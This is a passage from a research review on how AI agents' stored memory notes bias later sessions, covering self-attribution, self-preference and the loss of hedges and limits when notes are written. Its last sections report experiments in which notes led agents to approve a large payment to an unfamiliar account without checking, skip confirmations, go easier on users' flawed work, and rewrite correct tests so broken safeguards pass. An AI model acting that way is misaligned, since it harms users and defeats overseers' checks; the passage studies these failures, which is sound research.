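A model adopts a position when it accepts it on reading it, and maintains the position when it keeps it despite a reason to drop it. In the running example, the agent adopts its note if it starts work assuming that the vendor is at fault. It maintains the note if it still blames the vendor after seeing no outage on the vendor's status page. A conclusion is entrenched, in the sense of being hard to overturn, only if the model both adopts and maintains it.

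In Wang and Koch's results, whether models adopted a position depended heavily on how it was presented, but whether they kept it did not. GPT-4o adopted nearly every position. It kept 23% to 32% of them under all three framings, and the apparent author changed its persistence by no more than a percentage point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely adopted a supposed previous answer, but it kept 47% of the positions it did adopt.

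Multiplying the two rates roughly estimates how often a model would accept a false memory and maintain it after one objection. The estimates are about 3% for GPT-5.4, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 12% for Qwen-3.7-Max, 23% for GPT-4o and 86% for Qwen-2.5. They assume that the overall persistence rate applies to positions planted as memories, which is plausible because framing had so little effect on that rate.

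Wang and Koch compare the persistence to human commitment, in which people defend a view because they have already taken it, and write that the model defends the planted position "simply because it committed to it a round earlier". Their design doesn't establish this. The counterargument came in an independent call, which restated the dilemma and the planted position. On that description, the model's context didn't include its own adoption of the position, so that adoption couldn't have been its reason for defending it. A simpler explanation is that the second stage included only cases in which the planted sentence had already changed the model's original view, and in some of these the sentence still worked when presented with a counterargument.

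The persistence rates are still informative because an agent with a memory file is in a similar position. The software restates the note in every session, and the agent may have no record of having acted on it. Seven of the eight models abandoned the planted position more than half the time after a single argument.

### Wrong arguments from "a separate earlier session"

Notes often contain reasons as well as conclusions. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to their own arguments against an answer they have just given. The researchers instructed each of seven models to write a one- to ten-sentence argument for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In a fresh session, the same model answered the question normally. If it was right, they showed it the argument and asked again.

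One version presented the argument without a source. The other added that "this reasoning was produced by you in a separate earlier session". The statement was true, but it omitted that the model had written the argument on request. Of the experiments with labels, this one most closely resembles an agent reading its own notes.

The added sentence made every model abandon correct answers more often, with an average rise from 48.7% to 55.7%, or 7.1 percentage points before rounding. The size of the effect varied a great deal:

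| Model | Abandoned the right answer, no source given | Abandoned it, argument labelled as its own | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |

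Llama-3.1-8B had almost no room to get worse. The label's effect was smaller in larger Qwen models. But in most models, the argument itself lowered accuracy far more than the label did. GPT-5.1 gave up nearly a quarter of its correct answers when it wasn't told who had written the argument.

Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off reasoning in all the models to compare them on equal terms. That limits what the result implies for current agents, which usually reason before they act. A reasoning model might check the argument step by step and reject it, or it might use its reasoning to reconcile the argument with its answer. The comparison also didn't include a version that credited the same argument to a named third party, so some of the 7.1 points could come from giving any source at all. The researchers tested only wrong arguments against right answers, so they didn't find out whether the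 label would also help a model accept a sound correction from an earlier session, which is one of the main reasons to keep notes.

The subject of a question affected how often models abandoned correct answers much more than the label did. Averaged over models and conditions, they abandoned 20.9% of correct answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that models can verify an answer in mathematics, while it is easier to make a plausible case for the wrong side in fields that depend on interpretation. A note explaining why a customer complained or why a deployment failed will often be closer to those fields than to mathematics.

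### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Psychologists can change people's minds by having them write an essay for a view they don't hold. The shift is larger, or occurs only, when people believe they chose to write it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried this on GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on an unrelated topic, and then rated him on four questions. The prompt included an instruction not to base the ratings on the essay.

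GPT-4o's ratings moved strongly in the direction of whatever it had written. In the larger of two experiments, with 900 runs, Lehr and colleagues also varied whether the model seemed to have a choice. They either ordered it to write a positive or negative essay, or told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. Ratings after positive and negative essays differed by 3.2 standard deviations when the model was under orders and by 4.2 when it seemed to have a choice. Both differences are far larger than the effects usually seen in people.

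Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that a context window effect could explain much of this, since a model that has just written a page of praise is likely to continue in the same tone. They argue that this can't explain why the apparent choice increased the shift. To check whether the freely chosen essays were simply better, they had Claude 3.5 rate the essays for quality and positivity. Controlling for those ratings barely changed the result. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self.

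Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) replied in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* by repeating the first experiment in three ways. In each, either GPT-4o wrote the essay or the researchers supplied one. The ratings moved toward the essay's position in every case, including when the user had provided all of the text. Cummins and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to its context and that explaining the shift doesn't require inner conflict. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and reported new data that they believe invalidate the criticism.

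The critique is convincing about the basic shift. An essay by someone else is enough to produce it, so the shift can't be evidence that the model was defending its own work. The critique is less decisive about choice, because Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment that varied it. They argue that small changes in a prompt often have large and unintuitive effects. That is true, and the two versions did differ in more than choice, since only one explained which essay would be more useful. This gives reason to doubt that choice matters, but it doesn't show that choice is irrelevant.

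For an agent with memory, the effect of earlier text on later judgments may matter more than whether the model sees that text as its own. If the agent saves a one-sided report that a user requested and later rereads it, the report could bias a later assessment either way.

### Why a self-label can work in both directions

A self-label may add weight to whichever side carries it, whether that is the model's current answer or an objection to it. This would reconcile two results that seem to conflict: Gemma 3 12B kept an answer because it was its own, while Nikeghbal and colleagues' models gave up correct answers because the argument against them was their own. Wang and Koch's results with planted positions also fit, since the label moved models away from the views they had actually expressed.

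Criticism also influences models, often more strongly than seeing their own earlier answer does. Kumaran and colleagues built a statistical model in which final confidence depends on initial confidence, whether the first answer is visible, and the advice, with a separate weight for opposing advice. They fitted it to Gemma's answers on factual questions, and it predicted Gemma's behaviour on maths word problems fairly closely. This supports the idea of a few separate pressures more than that of a general drive to be consistent. A model that is overconfident in its notes may therefore still drop a correct note when a user objects without good reason.

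The web-shop agent may face this conflict in its next session. Suppose it reads the new error log, correctly concludes that a firewall rule is blocking the connection, and then opens its old note about the vendor. It reached the new conclusion in its own turn, but the note is also labelled as its own, so it could treat either as its view. Nikeghbal and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the correct answer was in the current session and the opposing argument was attributed to an earlier one. The label still made the model do worse. An old note could therefore overturn a better conclusion that the agent had just reached, as well as fill a gap in the evidence.

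How the software presents the note would then matter. Agents usually receive notes as the contents of a file, outside their own turns, so the large effects of placement that Tsui and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured may not carry over in full. The effects of wording probably will, and other wording may influence newer models more than a claim of ownership. GPT-5.4 adopted 12% of positions presented as its previous answer and 85% of those it was told to consider. A line such as "route payments around the vendor", in a file that the agent treats as instructions, could therefore have much more influence than "you previously suspected the vendor", even if both come from the same guess.

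## Whether models recognise and favour text they wrote

A later session may respond to a note's style as well as to any label on it. The web-shop agent wrote "the vendor's API may be unreliable; not checked" in phrasing that comes readily to that model. A new session of the same model might give the sentence extra credit even if nothing in the file names its author. Research on this covers three separate effects:

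- Self-recognition is the ability to tell one's own text from text by others. The agent has it if it can pick out its own entries in a file that colleagues also edit.
- Self-preference is the tendency to rate one's own text above comparable text by others. The agent shows it if it trusts its own entry over an equally well-supported one by a colleague, whether or not it can tell who wrote which.
- Self-attribution bias is a more favourable judgment of the same text when that text appears to be the model's own. The agent shows it if it finds the sentence about the vendor more convincing in its own earlier message than in a user's.

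### Recognition and preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines recognition and preference separately because a model can favour its own text without recognising it. For example, a model that favours short sentences will both write them and rate them highly.

"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" (Panickssery et al., 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. Each model saw one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model, and was asked either which was better or which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each model's preference for its own summaries was strongest when the alternative was written by a person. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases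 and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers averaged the results over both orders.

To test whether recognition causes preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. Training on 500 examples raised accuracy above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly in proportion, though the researchers acknowledge that a correlation can't establish the cause. They also labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then favoured whichever summary carried their own label. The swap made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

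### The familiarity explanation

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that models favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds each successive token of a text likely. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

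If a model assigned every token in a text a probability of one in four, the text's perplexity would be 4, the same as if the model were choosing among four equally likely options at each step. Models usually write tokens to which they assign high probability, so their own text tends to have low perplexity for them.

One study used conversations in which people had chosen the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. Several weaker models showed either no such gap or the opposite one.

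Wataoka and colleagues then compared the choices of six other models with the perplexity of the answers. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For a given difference in perplexity, most of the models treated their own answers and other models' answers about the same. This suggests that a model would favour a colleague's note as much as its own if the colleague wrote like the model. The explanation is least certain for GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from it.

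### Whether models can identify the author

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found almost no self-recognition. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote short essays, stories and explanations, then tried to name the author of each text from a list of all ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. GPT-5 once ruled itself out on the grounds that it hadn't been released yet. On the longer texts, 97.7% of the models' answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often associated good writing with these families.

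When the question was simply whether the model had written a given text, average accuracy was 82% on the shorter texts and 72% on the longer ones. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 90%.

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) traced much of the disagreement to how researchers ask the question. They tested up to 21 models and varied whether a model saw one text or two, and whether the texts were in a user's message or in the model's own earlier turns. Models were more accurate when they had two texts to compare, and also when the texts were in the user's message.

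Models also used the quality of a text to guess whether they had written it. When models compared two texts, how often a model preferred its own answers explained 61% to 89% of the variation in how often it recognised them, depending on the kind of task. A strong model can therefore seem to recognise its own writing when it is only picking the better answer.

Quality didn't fully explain the results. The researchers used ratings from a site where people vote on models' answers to estimate how well each model would do against an equally capable rival. When a user's message contained a pair of texts, the estimates were above chance for 21 of 23 model set-ups. When a single text appeared in the model's own turn, every estimate was within five points of chance.

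St. Amand and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim text by Alibaba's Qwen as its own. When it later ranked answers from many models, it put Qwen's an average of 1.14 places higher than it had before the training. This is better causal evidence than the earlier correlation, because changing which text the model claimed also changed which text it favoured. But the effect was largest when the training format most resembled the ranking task, so the model may partly have learned a habit of selecting Qwen's text.

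### Whether the preference survives a fair comparison

A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for this by comparing only answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored nearly equally. For each of 20 models, they measured how often it chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a designated answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own text, nine favoured other models' text and three showed almost no difference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against 42%. The matching depends on the scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a shared error in those scores wouldn't easily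 produce large effects in opposite directions.

Some of the remaining bias is a preference for a style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the size of the bias depends on both the style of an answer and the judge's training data. Rewriting both answers in the same style reduced the bias by a third to a half, according to the summary of that paper in Żatuchin's reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (October 2026).

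Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between a person's description of a product, a scientific paper or a film and a model's description of the same thing. The same five models had written the model descriptions. Let yᵢⱼ be the share of cases in which model j chose model i's text over the person's. Then

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall average, aᵢ is how appealing model i's writing is to all five models, bⱼ is how much model j likes model-written text in general, and eᵢⱼ is noise. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra preference for one's own writing.

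For products, the average share was 78.8% when models judged their own text and 77.5% when they judged another model's. Over all three subjects, γ was 1.9 percentage points, which chance could easily produce, and the data are hard to reconcile with a value above about 4 points. The shared preference was far larger. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the counts are public. A more important limit is that all five models came out in 2024 or earlier. The newer models Yang and colleagues tested differ so much from one another that an average near zero could hide real preferences in both directions.

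### The same code in two places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the text fixed and changed where it appeared. Models wrote patches (changes to code) for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Automated tests determined which patches actually worked. The model rated the patches in three arrangements:

- In a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message.
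- In the turn after its own, with the patch in the model's previous turn.
- In the same reply in which it wrote the patch.

The researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the ratings do no better than chance.

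When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC, which is the chance that a random working patch is rated above a random failing one, was 0.99 when the patch was in the user's message, 0.92 when the rating followed the model's own turn, and 0.89 when the patch and rating were in the same reply. Most of the decline came from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones.

The effect was much weaker for text that the model hadn't written. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even with the patches in Claude's own turn. Placing essays by other authors in the model's turn made some models more lenient and others harsher. Varying how much Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned before rating the security risk of code had no consistent effect on the bias.

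GPT-5 caught its own mistakes when they appeared in a user's message, so a general inability to see them can't explain its results. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognise their own answers in some way. That seems to conflict with the near-chance recognition that St. Amand and colleagues found for single texts in the model's own turn. The two results could both hold if some cue affects the model's ratings but the model can't use it when asked who wrote the text. Low perplexity could plausibly be that cue, but the experiment didn't test it.

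The self-correction blind spot that Tsui measured also depends on position, meaning whether the error is in the model's turn or the user's, yet it appears with planted errors that the model never made. The difference may arise because Tsui's models had to volunteer a correction, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating. Position may affect whether a model starts checking, and a direct request would remove much of that effect. In two small models, Tsui also found a pattern of internal activations that distinguished the model's turn from the user's. Shifting activations along this pattern made the models correct more errors in their own turn, so position has an effect inside the model that doesn't depend on the error.

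### Labels and position

Khullar and colleagues also left the code in the user's message and changed only the stated author. Each model's average rating usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt credited the code to that model, another model or nobody. They conclude that the code's position in the conversation creates the bias and that a stated author alone doesn't reliably do so.

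*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* seems to contradict this. Ten models from 2025 and 2026 each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences, then rated one another's choices. The sentences were prewritten, so no model's writing style could influence the ratings. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the choices and excluded two models that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. With labels, choices marked "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those marked "another language model", regardless of which model had made them. Six models raised scores for choices labelled as their own and lowered scores for those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for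 others'.

These two effects are similar in size relative to their scales. A difference of 0.43 is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of a ten-point range. The first team called its effect weak because position mattered much more, while the second had no position effect for comparison. The teams also tested different material, and a security flaw in code leaves less room for taste than a set of story elements. When the second team repeated its test on research proposals, the label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

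A label can also influence a model by including the model's name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to match good and bad words with the names of AI models. Without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), it showed no preference between its own name and a rival's. It strongly favoured the name ChatGPT when told that it was ChatGPT, and favoured the rival's name when told that it was the rival. The study tested names, not the model's own writing. However, an identity file such as OpenClaw's SOUL.md also tells a model who it is each time it starts, so the model might favour notes signed with the agent's name.

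### When the text arrives as a note

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In some runs they also repeated the step outside the model's own turn, in a user's message, a tool result or a block of system text marked as memory. The table shows how often models explicitly rejected the error on 30 maths problems per model.

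| Model | Only in its own reasoning | Repeated in a user's message | Repeated in a tool result | Repeated in a memory block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (thinking) | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 53% | 50% | 53% | 83% |

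In these tests, a memory block made models more likely to challenge the error. The comparison exaggerates the effect of position, though, because the wrong step appeared once in the first column and twice in the others, and repeating a claim draws attention to it. With Qwen2.5-72B, Chen and colleagues found that part of the improvement came from marking off the repeated claim and another part from the memory role. Models also often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so the change mainly made errors visible and did little to improve final accuracy. An agent that opens its notes may also have no instruction to check them.

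None of these experiments tested how a model treats its own note during ordinary work in a later session, so their implications for memory are inferred. The leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured should weaken, like the other effects of placement, when a note arrives outside the model's turn. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which has models review their work in a fresh session, relies on the same hypothesis for the blind spot but doesn't measure it directly. Neither effect should weaken when software reopens an old conversation, because that puts the earlier text back in the model's own turns.

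The effect of familiar wording could remain, because a note keeps its style wherever the software puts it. The effect is probably small, and in some models it may be reversed. It could also persist after an operator upgrades to a newer model. Żatuchin cites *Who Judges Matters* (2026), in which models favoured text from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, although they never judged their own text. Models' shared preference for model-written prose might matter more. If the memory file contains the agent's fluent paragraph about the vendor and a user's terse correction, the agent may find the paragraph more convincing. But choosing the more appealing product description is a different task from deciding which claim is true, so the preference may not carry over.

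The note should also still agree with what the model already tends to believe. Żatuchin makes this point about a question-answering experiment in which models favoured passages they had written. Such a passage restates the model's existing belief, so the model's preference for its own text looks the same as agreement with the content. A new session of the web-shop agent may accept the suspicion about the vendor because it would have guessed the same. Its agreement would then only weakly confirm the suspicion, since the same model made both guesses.

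A note is also loaded into the next session with labels and instructions. A heading such as "your notes" would probably have a modest effect on ratings, though the earlier experiments with planted answers suggest it can matter more when a model has no firm view of its own. An instruction to trust the file could have a much larger effect. By default, the models Chen and colleagues tested adopted a wrong claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time, but a single instruction to trust it without verifying removed that resistance.

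Position could still affect a note indirectly, when the agent writes it. At the end of a session, the web-shop agent decides whether its suspicion is sound enough to save. It is judging text it has just produced in its own turn, which is where GPT-5's ratings were least accurate. If the agent is too lenient, it may write a more confident note than the evidence supports, and moving the note into a file wouldn't correct the wording.

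## How notes lose hedges and limits when they are written

At the end of the first session, the web-shop agent had more information than it wrote down. A full account might have read: "According to the log, two of Tuesday's three runs hung at the call to the payment vendor. The vendor's API may be unreliable, but I haven't checked. A longer time limit let this deployment finish." A note that kept every such detail would be as long as the transcript, so the agent has to leave some out.

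Words that limit a claim, such as "may", "according to the log" and "on Tuesday", are easy to drop. Kwon (2026) argues in *Explicit, Not Longer* that developers tune memory systems for short records, speed and accurate retrieval, and that all three goals favor dropping words that don't carry the answer. *FACTWASH* (2026) points out that storing the shortened version makes the loss last, because the note is still there after the conversation that could have corrected it is gone.

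A note can lose four kinds of limit:

| Lost from the note | Wording that keeps it | Wording without it | What the next session is likely to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "The vendor's API may be unreliable; not checked" | "The vendor's API is unreliable" | Skip the vendor's status page |
| Condition | "Raised the time limit for this deployment" | "Raise the time limit for deployments" | Apply the fix where it doesn't belong |
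| Source | "Two hung calls in the deployment log" | "The vendor's API hangs" | Miss the log it could have reread |
| Date | "The API was timing out on Tuesday" | "The API times out" | Treat one bad morning as a lasting trait |

The agent actually wrote "the vendor's API may be unreliable; not checked", which keeps the hedge but omits the source and date. Repeated rewriting can remove more, but all four losses can happen the first time an agent writes something down.

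### Hedges and sources

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations and store them. Kwon gave them a casual, tentative remark that a fictional employee, Alice, had been promoted to administrator, phrased in five ways. Both products always stored it as a confident, dated fact. A control that stored each message word for word kept the tentative wording. When Kwon changed mem0's extraction model, each of the four models tried still removed the hedge from at least four of the five phrasings.

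Some kinds of hedge survive better than others. Zep, a memory service that stores facts as a graph, didn't turn "probably an admin" into a flat statement for any of 12 people, but it turned "rumor has it" into one for 11 of them. The kind of text also matters. In a labelled collection of memory entries that *Explicit, Not Longer* cites, 55% of entries based on conversational hearsay lost the claim's uncertainty or source, compared with 7% of those based on business email. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found a similar pattern in transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos, where summaries dropped conversational hedges and added a few formal ones, but not enough to make up for the loss. An agent's "I'm guessing it's the vendor" may therefore be more likely to disappear than "unverified".

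Kwon tested whether hedges affect decisions by giving five models a note about Alice and having them approve or refuse her requests. Alice had only viewer access, the lowest level. With an unhedged note that she was an administrator, all five models wrongly granted 81% of the requests. With "probably", two Claude models granted none and the other three granted 24% to 40%. With "recorded but never verified", no model granted more than 1%. But "reportedly" made no difference in four of the five models. In a later test with GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, wrong approvals based on hearsay fell to 5%. These results suggest that "not checked" would protect the web-shop agent well, as long as the words reach the next session.

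Naming a source had much less effect. Most models granted just as many requests when the note credited the claim to a user, or falsely to an official "system of record". So losing the source may not change what an agent does with a note, but the agent can no longer check the claim against it. An agent that knew its suspicion came from two lines in a log could reread them. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) proposes a store that keeps word-for-word evidence separate from the claims a model derives from it, and requires every claim to cite its evidence.

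### Dates and temporary states

A note can keep its date but lose the information that a situation was temporary. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave models pairs of statements that differed only in the form of the verb, such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". The first suggests a job that may not last. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model turned the temporary form into the permanent one ("The user works at Corvida") while leaving the permanent form alone. The opposite never happened. All 11 models tested showed this one-way loss, as did the released memory systems mem0, Graphiti and Letta.

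mem0 didn't keep explicit phrases much more often. In two tests of 128 notes each, it dropped "for now" from 91 and "at the moment" from 104. In most cases only a date remained, which shows when the user spoke but not whether they expected the situation to last. The loss was less common in real conversations, where each of the three main models removed the time limit from 5 to 9 of just under 30 statements that had no other time cue.

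The effect on later behaviour is less certain. GLM-5.2 acted without asking the user on 64% of notes that said "works" and 40% of notes that said "is working". Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller difference, another model showed the reverse, and others showed none. The web-shop agent could make the same change by turning "the API is timing out" into "the API times out", but the harm would depend on which model reads the note.

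### Conclusions broader than their source

Models also dropped conditions when they summarised text for people. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted three ways in which a summary can broaden a finding:

- It drops the quantity or group, so that a result about the participants in a trial becomes a result about patients in general.
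- It changes the past tense to the present, so that "was associated with" becomes "is associated with".
- It turns a description into a recommendation. In the running example, "a longer time limit got this deployment through" would become "use a longer time limit".

For example, one trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

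Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broad conclusions. The share was 26 to 73 percentage points higher in summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, depending on the model and the prompt. For Claude models, the difference ranged from −1 to 20 points. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of full articles with medical experts' summaries of the same articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries.

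The measure is strict and counts a change of tense as broadening even if the broader claim is true, because the researchers checked only whether summaries matched their sources. All ten models also date from March 2025 or earlier. Still, the models broadened claims when asked only to summarise, not to produce a lasting lesson. An agent that writes a note for future sessions has more reason to generalise, since a note that applies only to one past session is of little use later.

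### The scope of a memory

*The Memory Trap* gives a formal account of this kind of loss. Scope is the set of situations in which a stored preference, rule or conclusion is warranted. Let H be the history of the session in which the agent forms a memory, m the memory, and π the agent. *The Memory Trap* then distinguishes three sets of situations:

- sc(H) contains those in which the preference or procedure learned from the history is warranted.
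- sc(m) contains those that the wording of the memory covers.
- sc_π(m) contains those in which the agent acts on the memory.

Write-time overgeneralisation occurs when the wording covers situations that the history doesn't support, so that sc(m) \ sc(H) is not empty. Read-time overgeneralisation occurs when the agent acts on the memory in a situation x that lies outside both the history's scope and the memory's own wording:

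x ∈ sc_π(m), but x ∉ sc(m) and x ∉ sc(H)

Suppose the shop's owner said "just raise the limit, don't ask me" during Tuesday's deployment. Recording this as "raise time limits without asking" would be a write-time error. The note "on Tuesday, the owner let me raise the deployment limit without asking" would have the right scope. If a later session read that second note and changed the limit on customer refunds without asking, that would be a read-time error.

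Suppose an agent learns an action in one context, c₀, where it is right, but the action is harmful everywhere else. An agent that follows its notes exactly does no harm if the note is "act in c₀". If the note is shortened to "act", the agent's rate of harmful actions becomes P(x ≠ c₀), the chance that a later task comes from a different context. If nine tasks in ten do, the rate rises from 0% to 90%.

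The definitions also suggest that comparing notes with raw transcripts could separate the two errors. A note can cause both, but any unwarranted action caused by a raw transcript must be a read-time error, because the transcript is the history itself and its scope can't be too broad.

### One-off permissions that became standing rules

In the main experiment, each of five Claude models did small coding chores, such as deleting a to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "Go ahead, no need to check with me", and the model finished the task and wrote a note. In one note, the model wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

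A judge model rated each instruction and each note on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction, by an average of about two levels. Two other judges came within one level of the first on at least 94% of the notes. Between 69% and 94% of each model's notes stated a rule for future sessions.

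In a second version, the user gave no permission but said "you should prioritize speed here". The word "here" limits the request to the current task, but only 32 of 575 notes kept that limit. The judge classified 77% to 99% of each model's notes as recording a standing goal.

The researchers then loaded the notes into fresh sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks. In one task, a user asked the agent to apply a month-end payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unfamiliar account. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the account in all ten runs. With a note from an earlier task that involved deleting some benchmark results, it applied the configuration in all ten.

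Across all scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions less than 1% of the time without memory. With notes about not asking for permission, the rates rose to 66% to 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35% to 58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from coding chores, but they had about as much effect on everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit. The notes also led agents to skip optional checks that wouldn't have disturbed anyone, so a request not to interrupt the user had made them less cautious in general.

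### Requests for kindness and repairs to tests

The same thing happened with feedback. Some users described a painful event and asked for kindness, while others complained that uncritical feedback had harmed them. The models' notes from these conversations changed how they judged unrelated work. After notes about kindness, all five models chose the user's weaker poem more often, by 26 to 35 percentage points, and Sonnet 4.6's rate of missed errors on incorrect maths solutions rose from 22% to 29%. One solution ended with a slip in simplifying a fraction. Opus 4.7 missed the slip in two of ten runs without memory. When it was given a note about kindness, it missed the slip with nine of the ten notes.

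Without memory, models claimed flaws in at most 4% of a set of sound arguments. With notes asking for rigour, four of the five models claimed flaws in 46% to 65% of them. About 92% of the notes about rigour contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, compared with 48% of the notes about kindness.

In the third experiment, which didn't depend on a user's preference, the agent repaired failing tests in a small code repository. The code was correct and the tests were out of date, so the right fix was to change the tests. After ten such sessions, the agent had typically written a note to treat the code as correct and update the test. The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where the test was right and the code contained a broken safeguard. In one case, a permission check gave unknown users administrator rights, including the right to delete.

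When agents had their notes, they often rewrote the correct test so that it passed. In 79% of the tests that no longer caught the defect, the agent had kept the same check but changed the expected result to the faulty one. The table shows rates for this experiment and for the everyday tasks in which the agent should have asked for confirmation.

| Model | Unsafe actions: no memory | With transcript | With own note | Defects hidden: no memory | With transcript | With own note |
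|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Fable 5, the strongest model, was the least affected, although a safety filter ended 39% of the test-repair sessions in which it had notes, which lowers its figure for hidden defects. Among the other models, the more capable ones weren't always less affected. On ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification and so can't be passed honestly, notes from the test repairs raised the cheating rate by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and by 45 points for Opus 4.8, from 29% to 74%. Fable 5's rate rose from 18% to 19%.

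### How much the wording explains

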